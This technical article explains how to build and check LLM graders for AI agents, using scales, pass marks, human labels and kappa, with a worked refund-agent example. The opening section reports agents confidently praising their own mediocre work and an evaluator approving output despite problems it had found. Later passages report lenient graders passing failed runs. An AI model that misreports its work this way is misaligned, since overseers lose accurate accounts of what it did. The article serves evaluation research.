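In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of separating the agent that builds an application from the agent that evaluates it. Both ran on Claude models. The engineer had noticed that agents asked to assess their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in matters of taste, such as visual design, but it also occurred on tasks with a verifiable result.

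Using a separate evaluator didn't eliminate the leniency by itself. In early runs, the evaluator found genuine problems, then concluded they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer read its logs for judgements he or she disagreed with and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds of this, the grading seemed reasonable. For visual design, the engineer also gave the evaluator sample grades with detailed score breakdowns.

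The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and tested the database and the connections between the program's parts, so it didn't have to rely on the builder's description of its work. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished, in one case with 27 criteria. A stage failed if any of its grades fell below a fixed threshold.

In one comparison, an agent working alone produced a game-making program whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the full system also had a planning agent that wrote a much more ambitious specification. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Anthropic's account shows that an evaluator can become stricter,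 but it gives no error rates, so we don't know how many false passes remain or how many good results the evaluator rejects.

The engineer found it much easier to tune a separate grader to be critical than to make an agent critical of its own work. When a stronger Claude model came out, the engineer cut the evaluation to a single check at the end, and judged it unnecessary for tasks that the new model could already do reliably. That advice is for teams that use an evaluator to improve the work, but a team that reports a success rate needs a grader even for a good agent, because it has no other way to know how often the agent succeeds.

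The refund team could tune its grader the same way, by reading false passes and rewriting the prompt, but it should use runs other than the 200 labelled ones. If it adjusted the prompt until the grader agreed with those 200, the grader would look more accurate on them than it is on the other 1,000.

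## Choosing the scale and the pass mark

The refund grader's 1,000 scores give a success rate of 85% with a pass mark of 0.8, 72% with 0.9 and 43% with 0.95. The same grader can also judge the same output differently if the team asks for a score from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, which is called scale sensitivity. For example, a run that scores 0.8 out of 1 may not score 4 out of 5 or 80 out of 100.

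### The same output on different scales

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to six benchmarks on 13 ranges, including 0 to 1. It kept the prompt and the answers the same and converted every score to a 100-point scale. The 0-to-1 range lowered the average score by 0.5 to 4.4 points compared with a 0-to-5 range. Individual scores moved more. The share that shifted by more than 10 points ranged from 5% on a set of difficult open-ended requests to 28% on a test of following explicit instructions.

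Some of those shifts would probably have happened without a change of scale, because GPT-5-mini doesn't always repeat its scores. The same group measured this on other benchmarks in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). When GPT-5-mini scored each item twice with the same prompt and the least random setting, the two scores matched on 64% to 83% of items.

Stronger graders were less sensitive to the score range. When it changed from 0–5 to an odd 0.74–1.48, 13% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found the same sensitivity in Llama and Qwen models of several sizes that graded summaries.

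Changing the scale affected the models' scores more than their ranking. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, eight models that answered the open-ended requests ranked in the same order on all six scales checked, although two of the scales lowered the average score by more than 9 points. A team can therefore compare two agents on the same scale with more confidence than it can compare one agent's score with a fixed pass mark.

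### Which scale agrees best with people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with human graders on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on each. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The study did not test a scale of 0 to 1.

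The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_items is the variance from real differences between items, V_raters is the variance from some raters scoring everything higher than others do, and V_error is the remaining disagreement. An ICC of 1 means the raters gave identical scores.

Ordinary correlation ignores V_raters, so it doesn't detect a constant shift between raters. Suppose people rate four refund runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the grader gives each run 0.2 more. The correlation is 1, because the two sets of scores differ only by a constant. V_items is 0.067, V_raters is 0.02 and V_error is 0, so the ICC is 0.77. With a pass mark of 0.8, people would pass one run and the grader would pass two.

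Shifts like this can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

These are the ICCs that Li and colleagues found between the average human score and the average model score:

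| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Models and people agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on 0 to 10, both overall and on most kinds of item. The average gap between their scores was 11.1% of the scale on 0 to 5, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10. But 0 to 10 was the best scale for chatbot answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people least on 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues' description of 0 to 10 as "consistently the weakest choice" is too strong.

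The differences between scales are also small compared with the effect of temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, and far smaller than the effect of the kind of item. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78 when only its temperature changed.

The low figure for the 0 to 10 scale may be due as much to the people as to the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly more on that scale than on the others, but the people agreed with one another least on it. Agreement among the six men was 0.90 on the 0 to 5 scale and 0.84 on the 0 to 10 scale. A team that asks people for numerical ratings should expect the scale to affect those too.

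Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, did compare a 0-to-1 scale with human ratings. Ten models rated about 1,000 sentences for either sentiment or toxicity, and the researchers converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale that people had used:

| Scale given to the models | Average distance from the human rating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.43 |
| 0 to 1, two decimal places | 0.44 |
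| 1 to 7 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.58 |

The finer scales had an advantage here because the human rating was averaged over 10 or more people. The average was usually not a whole number, so a model limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 could rarely match it exactly. The −3 to 3 scale did worst mainly because models rated toxicity too high on it, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral" instead of the middle of the range.

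These results give no reason to avoid a 0 to 1 scale, but they don't show that it is best for judging whether an agent finished a task. Both studies with human ratings used short texts, and neither involved an outcome that could be checked in a database. To find out whether 0 to 5 would work better, the refund team can grade its labelled runs on both scales and compare the AUROC.

### Why scores bunch together

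Many graders use only a few of the numbers on their scale. GPT-5-mini gave full marks in 79% of its evaluations on the 0-to-5 scale, and most of the average scores that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected were between 0.90 and 1.0. These high scores are partly deserved, since current models answer many questions well.

Scores also cluster on familiar numbers. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 59% of its evaluations, although 7.0 is only 80% of the way up the range. No team would choose such a range, but the result suggests the model picked a number that looked like a high mark without working out where it fell in the range. Kim and colleagues don't know what causes this.

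Scores can bunch at just a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai law essays on a scale with half points and gave all 15 essays in one comparison either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes earlier work in which other graders gave mostly middle scores and avoided both ends of the scale. A pass mark of 0.9 would fail almost everything graded this way.

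For the refund agent, 850 of the 1,000 runs scored exactly 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1.0. Any pass mark above 0.8 and up to 0.9 gives a success rate of 72%, but a pass mark of 0.91 gives 43%. The rate also falls from 72% to 43% if the rule is "above 0.9" instead of "at least 0.9". If a report gives only "pass mark 0.9", readers can't tell which rule was used, and the choice changes the success rate by 29 points.

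### Alternatives to a score from 0 to 1

**A yes-or-no verdict** needs no pass mark. The model still applies its own threshold for what counts as good enough, but the team can't see that threshold and can change it only by rewording the prompt.

In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), three models graded research reports against written conditions. Their agreement with people, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer), was between 0.72 and 0.76 when they answered yes or no, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. It may, but most of the drop could come from having a third option, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common answers and 0.33 with three.

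*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recommends the opposite for grading agents' tool calls. Its graders could answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and when the researchers converted every 0.5 to a 0 or a 1, the new ranking of graders had almost no relation to the old one. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded graders for being unsure. The researchers also never asked the graders for a yes or no, so the result supports offering "cannot tell" more than it supports giving half marks.

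**A short scale with every level described.** A refund grader could use three levels:

- **2:** The agent made the right decision, the payment record matches it, and everything the agent told the customer about it was true.
- **1:** The decision and the payment record were right, but the agent told the customer something false.
- **0:** The decision or the payment was wrong.

A pass mark of 2 now has a definite meaning, unlike 0.9. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes every level for the same reason. For some criteria it uses yes or no, because even experts would struggle to tell five levels apart.

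*PersistBench* (2026) tried scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples, and its three graders agreed with one another most on the 5-point scale. That doesn't show that they also agreed most with people on that scale.

**A sum of yes-or-no conditions.** *Prosa* (2026) grades chatbots this way, with all the conditions for a question in a single call:

score = 100 × conditions met / total conditions

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that raters agreed more when yes-or-no conditions replaced graded scales. Adding those conditions into a score suits a comparison of chatbots, but for refunds it has the same weakness as partial credit, since a run could score 80 even if the customer never received the money.

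G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the score the model writes. If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.6, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.1, the score is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.5. This separates runs that would otherwise tie, which gives the team more places to put a pass mark.

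The result is still an average score, not a chance of success, and some providers don't reveal the probabilities. The probabilities may also reflect the model's general bias toward certain numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* cites 2026 work that estimates this bias by asking models for random numbers, then corrects the probabilities for it.

The yes-or-no conditions are the best choice for the refund agent because they show which condition a run failed, and the success rate doesn't depend on where scores cluster. A numerical score is more useful for deciding which runs a person should review first.

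### The wording and order of the scale

The numbers attached to the levels can affect the grade even when the descriptions stay the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, seven models graded answers with the usual numbering, where 5 might mean "excellent", and again with the numbering reversed, so that 1 meant "excellent". The researchers converted the reversed scores back to the usual scale and compared the two sets. They also repeated the grading with the usual numbering to see how often each model's scores changed without the reversal.

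Reversing the scale caused extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 98% of the time, but gave an equivalent score on the reversed scale only 81% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated itself less often (86%) and gave an equivalent score 82% of the time. Without the repeat test, the two models would have seemed about equally sensitive to the numbering. Nobody needs a reversed scale in practice, so higher numbers should mean better work. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* also cites evidence that the order of the levels and their labels can shift scores.

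Telling the grader what earns the maximum score makes its scores depend less on the scale's range. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the share of mathematics scores that shifted by more than 10 points when the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2 fell from 65% to 3%. For open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%, probably because "fully correct" has a less definite meaning there.

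Longer instructions can also change which errors a grader makes without changing how many. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their ten models the right answers to difficult questions and had them mark 600 responses as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the amount of detail in the prompt hardly affected it. That figure may be too high, because the right verdict for most items came from near-unanimous agreement among the graders themselves. But false passes made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. A team that rewrites its prompt should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity again, even if overall agreement with people hasn't changed.

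### Grading the same run again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much repeated scores vary by having two small OpenAI models score 58 answers from 1 to 10, 50 times each. The intraclass correlation between repeated scores was 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other, and a single score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.2 points. That is about 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1, enough to move a run from 0.9 to 0.8.

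The ICCs make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because nearly all the answers were good, with averages above 9, and when items barely differ, even a little noise lowers the ICC. But newer models can be inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 judged chatbot answers three times and gave the same judgement all three times in only 61% of cases.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between verdicts but doesn't remove it. In Yagubyan's test on choices between two answers, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13% to 3% for one model and from 14% to 8% for the other.

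Much of this noise cancels out in an average. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. If the refund team graded its 1,000 runs again, it should get about the same success rate, although a different set of runs would pass. A single verdict needs more care if it decides a customer's case or a bill.

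The team could grade each run three times and average the scores. Averaged scores can fall between the usual values, so the pass mark would also have to be set on averaged scores. Averaging does not correct a grader that is consistently too lenient. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made essay scores more stable, but the models still agreed less closely with a trained human rater than a second human did on three of four sets of essays.

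### Setting the pass mark on labelled runs

A higher pass mark trades false passes for false rejections, so the right mark depends on what each error costs. A team can set it in four steps:

1. Estimate the cost of a false pass and of a false rejection.
2. Group the labelled runs by score and work out the share that succeeded at each score.
3. Find the lowest score whose success share is above the break-even point, and use it as the pass mark.
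4. Fix the mark, the prompt and the grading model, then measure the errors on labelled runs that the team didn't use to set the mark.

The break-even point is:

cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false rejection)

If a run succeeded with probability p, passing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × the loss from a false pass, and rejecting it has an expected loss of p × the loss from a false rejection. The two are equal at the break-even point.

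Suppose a false pass costs the shop $15, for an angry customer and a late payment, and a false rejection costs $5, for an employee to check a run that was fine. The break-even point is 15/20, or 75%. The 200 labelled refund runs scored as follows:

| Score | Successes | Failures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 13 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 15 | 42% |
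| Below 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 17% |

A score of 0.9 is just above the break-even point and 0.8 is far below it, so the pass mark should be 0.9. Adding up the costs gives the same answer:

| Rule | False passes (of 60 failures) | False rejections (of 140 successes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 35 | 5 | $550 |
| The grader's own verdict | 27 | 7 | $440 |
| At least 0.9 | 20 | 16 | $380 |
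| At least 0.95 | 7 | 61 | $410 |
| 1.0 only | 2 | 106 | $560 |

The costs don't have to be exact, because 0.9 is the cheapest of the four pass marks whenever a false pass costs between about 0.7 and 3.5 times as much as a false rejection. If a false pass cost $25, the break-even point would be 83% and the mark should rise to 0.95.

The small number of labels is a bigger source of doubt. Only 58 labelled runs scored 0.9, and the 95% interval for the share that succeeded is about 65% to 86%. That range includes the break-even point of 75%, so the team can't be sure that 0.9 is a better pass mark than 0.95, though it can be fairly sure that 0.8 is too low.

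With a pass mark of 0.9, the 20 false passes nearly cancel the 16 false rejections, so the reported success rate of 72% is close to the true rate of 70%. That is a bad reason to choose 0.9, because the balance depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent's true rate rose to 90% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the reported rate would be 83%.

### Testing the pass mark on other runs

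A pass mark chosen on the labelled runs, like a prompt tuned on them, looks better than it is, so the $380 is probably a little too low. The effect is small when there are few possible marks, but it grows with every extra prompt and scale the team tries.

To get a fair figure, the team could set the mark on 100 of the labelled runs and test it on the other 100. About 30 of the test runs would be failures. If the grader rejected 20 of them, its specificity would be 67%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 81%. That interval is wide, so it would be better to label more runs. The team can use all 200 runs to measure the errors in the grader's own verdict, because it didn't use the labels to choose that verdict.

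A well-placed pass mark can prevent many grading errors, as Sunkavalli's test on essays shows. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, a harsh, inexpensive Amazon model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, as measured against the human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average harshness and corrected for it, which has the same effect as lowering the pass mark. Among essays not used for the correction, 10% were then wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed.

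That is a large improvement, but it still leaves 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the mark. The remaining errors come from the grader's weak ability to tell good essays from bad ones, which no pass mark can fix. More human scores wouldn't have helped much. Averaged over all the models, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, to 162 with 30 and to 160 with 100.

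A pass mark also applies to only one version of one model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points, so a team that updated its grader and kept the old mark would have seen what looked like a sharp decline in quality, even though the essays hadn't changed. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. The refund team can keep a fixed set of runs and regrade them with a new model before switching to it.

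## Checking the grader against human ratings

A grader's measured error rates are only as good as the human labels behind them. If the labelled runs differ from ordinary traffic, or the people who rated them made mistakes, the sensitivity and specificity will be wrong too. A sound check follows this order:

1. Draw runs at random from real traffic.
2. If failures are rare, add extra ones and record the sampling weights.
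3. Set some runs aside for a final test.
4. Have at least two people rate each run separately, without seeing the grader's verdict.
5. Measure how often those people agree.
6. Settle their disputes and give each run a final label.
7. Compare the final labels with the grader's verdicts.
8. Read the runs on which they differ, and correct the prompt, the criterion or the label.
9. Test the finished grader on the runs set aside.

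### Choosing the runs

Anthropic suggests starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. This works well for finding an agent's faults but poorly for measuring a grader, because a sample of failures can't show how often the grader rejects good work. The sample also contains only failures that somebody noticed, and people tend to miss false passes.

The runs used to check the grader should come from the agent that the team is measuring. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on a simulated iPhone, compared one grader with human raters on runs from three agents. The grader agreed with the raters on 89% of 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 81% of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% of 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the drop may be due to chance, and the raters of the two smaller sets had calibrated less with one another. But a team that checked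 its grader only on Opus and then switched agents would not have known that agreement might be lower.

The format matters as well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested graders on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. A model that another group had trained to grade web-browsing agents was right on 76% of these runs, slightly below the worst of the 30 graders in the main comparison. For the refund agent, the format includes everything that reaches the grader. If the live system shortens long conversations before grading them, the check has to shorten them in the same way.

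Published comparisons are still useful for drawing up a shortlist of graders. The phone runs came from six older benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeatedly picked the best grader on five of them and tested it on the sixth, where it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best grader for that benchmark.

Random sampling gives an imprecise estimate of specificity when failures are rare. If an agent fails 5% of the time, 200 random runs contain about ten failures. A grader that rejects five of the ten has a specificity of 50%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. The team can find more failures by sampling more of the runs that probably failed, such as those that led to a complaint. Taking the extra runs only from those the grader rejected would be a mistake, because that group contains no false passes.

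The refund team's 200 labelled runs are a random sample with 60 failures. Suppose it wants more failures to study, so it labels another 200 from its next 1,000 runs, of which the grader again passed 800:

| | Runs in traffic | Runs labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complained later | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| No complaint | 900 | 150 | 6 |

Each labelled run's weight is the number of runs in traffic it represents. Without weights, runs that led to complaints would make up a quarter of the result instead of a tenth.

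### Labelling the runs

Each person should rate without seeing the grader's score or the other person's label. A rater who has just read the grader's output, "0.9. The agent confirmed that the refund is on its way", has less reason to open the payment record.

Human raters need at least as much evidence as the grader. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, Apple's benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three experts exactly what the grader received, including a list of changes to the database. When raters and grader see the same evidence, any disagreement comes from differences in judgement. Matching the evidence is enough only if it includes the end state, so the people who label refund runs should see the payment record even if the grader doesn't.

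Having two people rate the same runs shows how reliable the human labels are. In *iOSWorld*, four people divided the 128 Opus runs among themselves, so each run had one rater. The grader agreed with one rater on 83% of that person's runs and with another on 96%. The first rater may have had harder runs, made more mistakes or read the criteria differently, and the data can't show which. If two ratings for every run cost too much, two people can both rate a random part of the sample.

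The team should calculate human agreement before the raters discuss anything, because afterwards it mostly reflects the discussion. The team can then settle disputes by discussion or majority vote. The nine graduate students who labelled the phone runs discussed each disagreement until they reached a final label, while Ma and colleagues took the majority label from three raters. Discussion catches slips, such as an overlooked line in the log, but a confident rater can sway the other. A majority vote avoids that, but two raters who missed the line can outvote the one who saw it.

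### Comparing the labels with the verdicts

Here are the refund team's additional 200 runs, before weighting:

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Run truly failed | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The grader matches the human labels on 162 of 200 runs (81%). It passes 114 of the 120 runs labeled as successes (95% sensitivity) and fails 48 of the 80 labeled as failures (60% specificity). Of the 146 runs it passes, 32 are false passes (22%).

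Some of the 81% agreement would occur by chance. The grader passes 73% of runs and people pass 60%. If the grader had assigned its 146 passes and 54 rejections at random, both would on average pass 0.73 × 0.60 = 43.8% of runs and both would reject 0.27 × 0.40 = 10.8%, so chance agreement is 54.6%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

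κ = (0.81 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Kappa applies to verdicts, and the intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical scores.

Kappa is most useful when nearly all runs have the same outcome. If 95% of runs succeed, a grader that passes every run agrees with human raters 95% of the time. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is zero.

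In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a model plays the user, and a separate grader checks whether that simulated user behaved plausibly. The grader agreed with a human rater on 77% of 100 runs. The rater had passed 90 of those runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed on 90%. The actual grader caught only four of the ten runs the rater had failed, and its kappa was 0.14.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the agent's success rate even when the grader stays the same. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a kappa of 0.58 when 60% of runs succeed and 0.44 when 95% do. Teams should therefore report the full table, from which readers can calculate every other figure.

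For the refund agent, the weights still have to go in:

| | No complaint (× 6) | Complaint (× 2) | Total labelled | Estimate for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, passed | 109 | 5 | 114 | 664 |
| Success, rejected | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Failure, passed | 18 | 14 | 32 | 136 |
| Failure, rejected | 17 | 31 | 48 | 164 |

After weighting, 700 of the 1,000 runs succeeded. Sensitivity is 664/700 (95%), specificity is 164/300 (55%), and 17% of passes are false. These figures match the team's random sample, though real samples would rarely match so closely. The unweighted specificity of 60% was too high because the grader caught 31 of the 45 failures that led to complaints but only 17 of the 35 others. Customers who complain later have often shown their annoyance in the chat, which the grader reads.

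The additional sample gives the team 80 more failures to read. By itself, it measures specificity barely more precisely than the random sample does, because its 45 failures with complaints represent only 90 of the 300 failures in traffic. Oversampling helps more with an agent that rarely fails.

### Reading the disagreements

A disagreement between the grader and the human labels can come from conflicting rules in the prompt. Langfuse, which makes software for testing and monitoring language models, gives an example in its guide to checking graders. The grader judged whether each of 35 support conversations had been escalated to a human, and it differed from the labels on one. In that conversation, the customer threatened to email the company's CEO and then refused the agent's offer to escalate the problem. One rule in the prompt counted a plan to contact a person directly as an escalation,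 and another counted a refused transfer as no escalation. The team had to choose which rule took priority before anyone could say whether the grader was right.

The direction of the errors shows what to change in the prompt. Wang and colleagues examined the phone runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong:

| Grading model | Runs examined | False passes | False rejections | Most common causes |
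|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 18 | 30 | Judging from the last screenshot when the agent had finished earlier |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 71 | 7 | Overlooking a condition such as "nearest", or accepting partial work |

An instruction to read the whole record would address GPT-5-mini's main fault. A list of conditions to check one by one makes more sense for Qwen. If a team told both to "be stricter", GPT-5-mini would probably get worse.

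In some of these cases, the criterion was arguably at fault. One task was "Start chatting in message." The agent opened a new conversation. The benchmark counted this as success, but the graders required a sent message, as many people would.

Faulty grading can also understate an agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Because the set-up changed too, we don't know how much of the rise came from fixing the grading.

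The refund team can read the 32 false passes and 6 false rejections in its additional sample and use them to revise the prompt. It can then test the revised grader on the random sample, provided it hasn't used those runs to change the prompt. If the team revises the prompt again in response to the result, it will need new runs for the next test, because the random sample will have influenced the prompt.

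Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once a grader has proved reliable. A change to the grading model, the agent or the refund policy is a good reason to label runs again sooner.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Whether 81% is a good result depends on how often people agree with each other. If two careful people agreed on 95% of the refund runs, the grader would have plenty of room to improve. If they agreed on 82%, a better prompt would achieve little until the team had clarified the criterion.

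Four checks from 2026 give agreement figures for agents' runs, including the three studies of phone and tool-using agents above. The fourth is *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the simulated iPhone from *iOSWorld* to requests that leave out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant". The agent has to infer the missing details from the user's history or ask for them.

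| Study | Labelled runs | Raters per run | Agreement between people | Agreement of grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 | 2–4 | 88% | 76% to 91% (30 graders) |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 | 3 | 89% (κ 0.78) | 86% (κ 0.71) |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 | 1 | Not measured | 89% (κ 0.77) |
| Ning and colleagues | 100 | 1 | Not measured | 97% (κ 0.94) |

On the phone runs, the best grader matched the human labels 91% of the time, after those labels had been corrected through discussion. Two people agreed with each other 88% of the time before discussion. A single person would also match the corrected labels more often than they matched another person, so the gap doesn't show that the grader is more accurate than a person.

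In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the reported agreement implies that the three experts were unanimous on 84 runs and split two to one on 16, so each expert differed from the majority on about five runs on average. The grader differed on 14. The experts have a small advantage in this comparison because their own votes help form the majority. Even so, the grader is further from expert level than it appears from comparing 86% with 89%. A fairer test would compare the grader with each expert in turn, then compare each expert with the others in the same way.

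Two graders with similar agreement can produce very different success rates. Human raters judged 53% of the phone runs successful. A grader built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched the human ratings on 80% of runs, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them on 79%. The Qwen grader passed 98% of the successes but rejected only 60% of the failures, so it would give a success rate of 71%. The Claude grader passed 67% of the successes and rejected 93% of the failures, so it would give 39%.

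Choosing a grader by agreement alone can therefore give a team the wrong kind of error. Ma and colleagues compared four models with the experts' majority label:

| Grader | Agreement | Failed runs passed (of 56) | Successful runs rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 | 18 |

Qwen agreed with the experts most often, but the researchers chose Claude because it passed only two runs that the experts had failed. Claude underestimates the success rate, passing 34 of the 100 runs compared with the experts' 44. This strictness suits a benchmark whose authors would rather understate an agent's ability, and it would suit a release gate for payments. It would work poorly for billing, because the seller would lose the fee for more than a quarter of the agent's successes.

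A larger model is not always a better grader. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini had a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels, while the full GPT-5.4 had only 0.51, the lowest of six models. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 27 of the 128 runs and wrongly passed one. It was also the strictest grader in *MM-ToolSandBox*, so its strictness probably isn't specific to one set of tasks.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether graders favour agents from their own model family. Jang and colleagues graded OpenAI agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, then graded the same runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The pass rate was 3 points higher on average with Gemini, whereas favouritism by the OpenAI grader would have made it lower. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, however, the Qwen grader scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini grader did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. A team can test for this by labelling runs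 from its own agent, which it has to do anyway.

### Which tasks allow high agreement

People and graders both do well when the record in front of them contains the answer. Jang and colleagues broke the iPhone tasks down into 1,090 separate conditions and counted how often the grader and the human rater differed:

| Type of condition | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| The agent tapped or selected something | 0% |
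| The agent opened an app | 11.5% |
| The agent sent or confirmed something | 11.8% |
| The agent reported the right answer | 15.1% |
| Other conditions that depend on meaning | 15.6% |

The zero comes from only 27 conditions, but a tap is visible in the log and leaves little to interpret. Judging whether a summary is correct requires deciding what it had to include.

A reference answer leaves the grader much less to interpret. In *iPrefBench*, the grader received the user's profile and the intended values, such as the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. It only had to compare them with what the agent had done, and it agreed with human raters on 97% of runs. Agreement was 8 percentage points higher than in *iOSWorld*, which used a similar simulated phone, but *iPrefBench* also used a newer grading model, Claude Sonnet 5.

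Judging research ideas is much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the benchmark's 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers.

Guessing would score 50% on such pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.54 for a score of 77% and about 0.20 for the best model's 60%. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, it was 0.78 for the experts and 0.71 for the grader. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the best model's score runs from about 50% to 69%, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

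The researchers reached 77% agreement only after discussing their disagreements and revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that researchers had marked with "strong" confidence. Agreement on an unfiltered set of proposals would probably be lower. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both figures. But there is still no record to check for which proposal is better, as there is a payment record to check for whether a refund went through.

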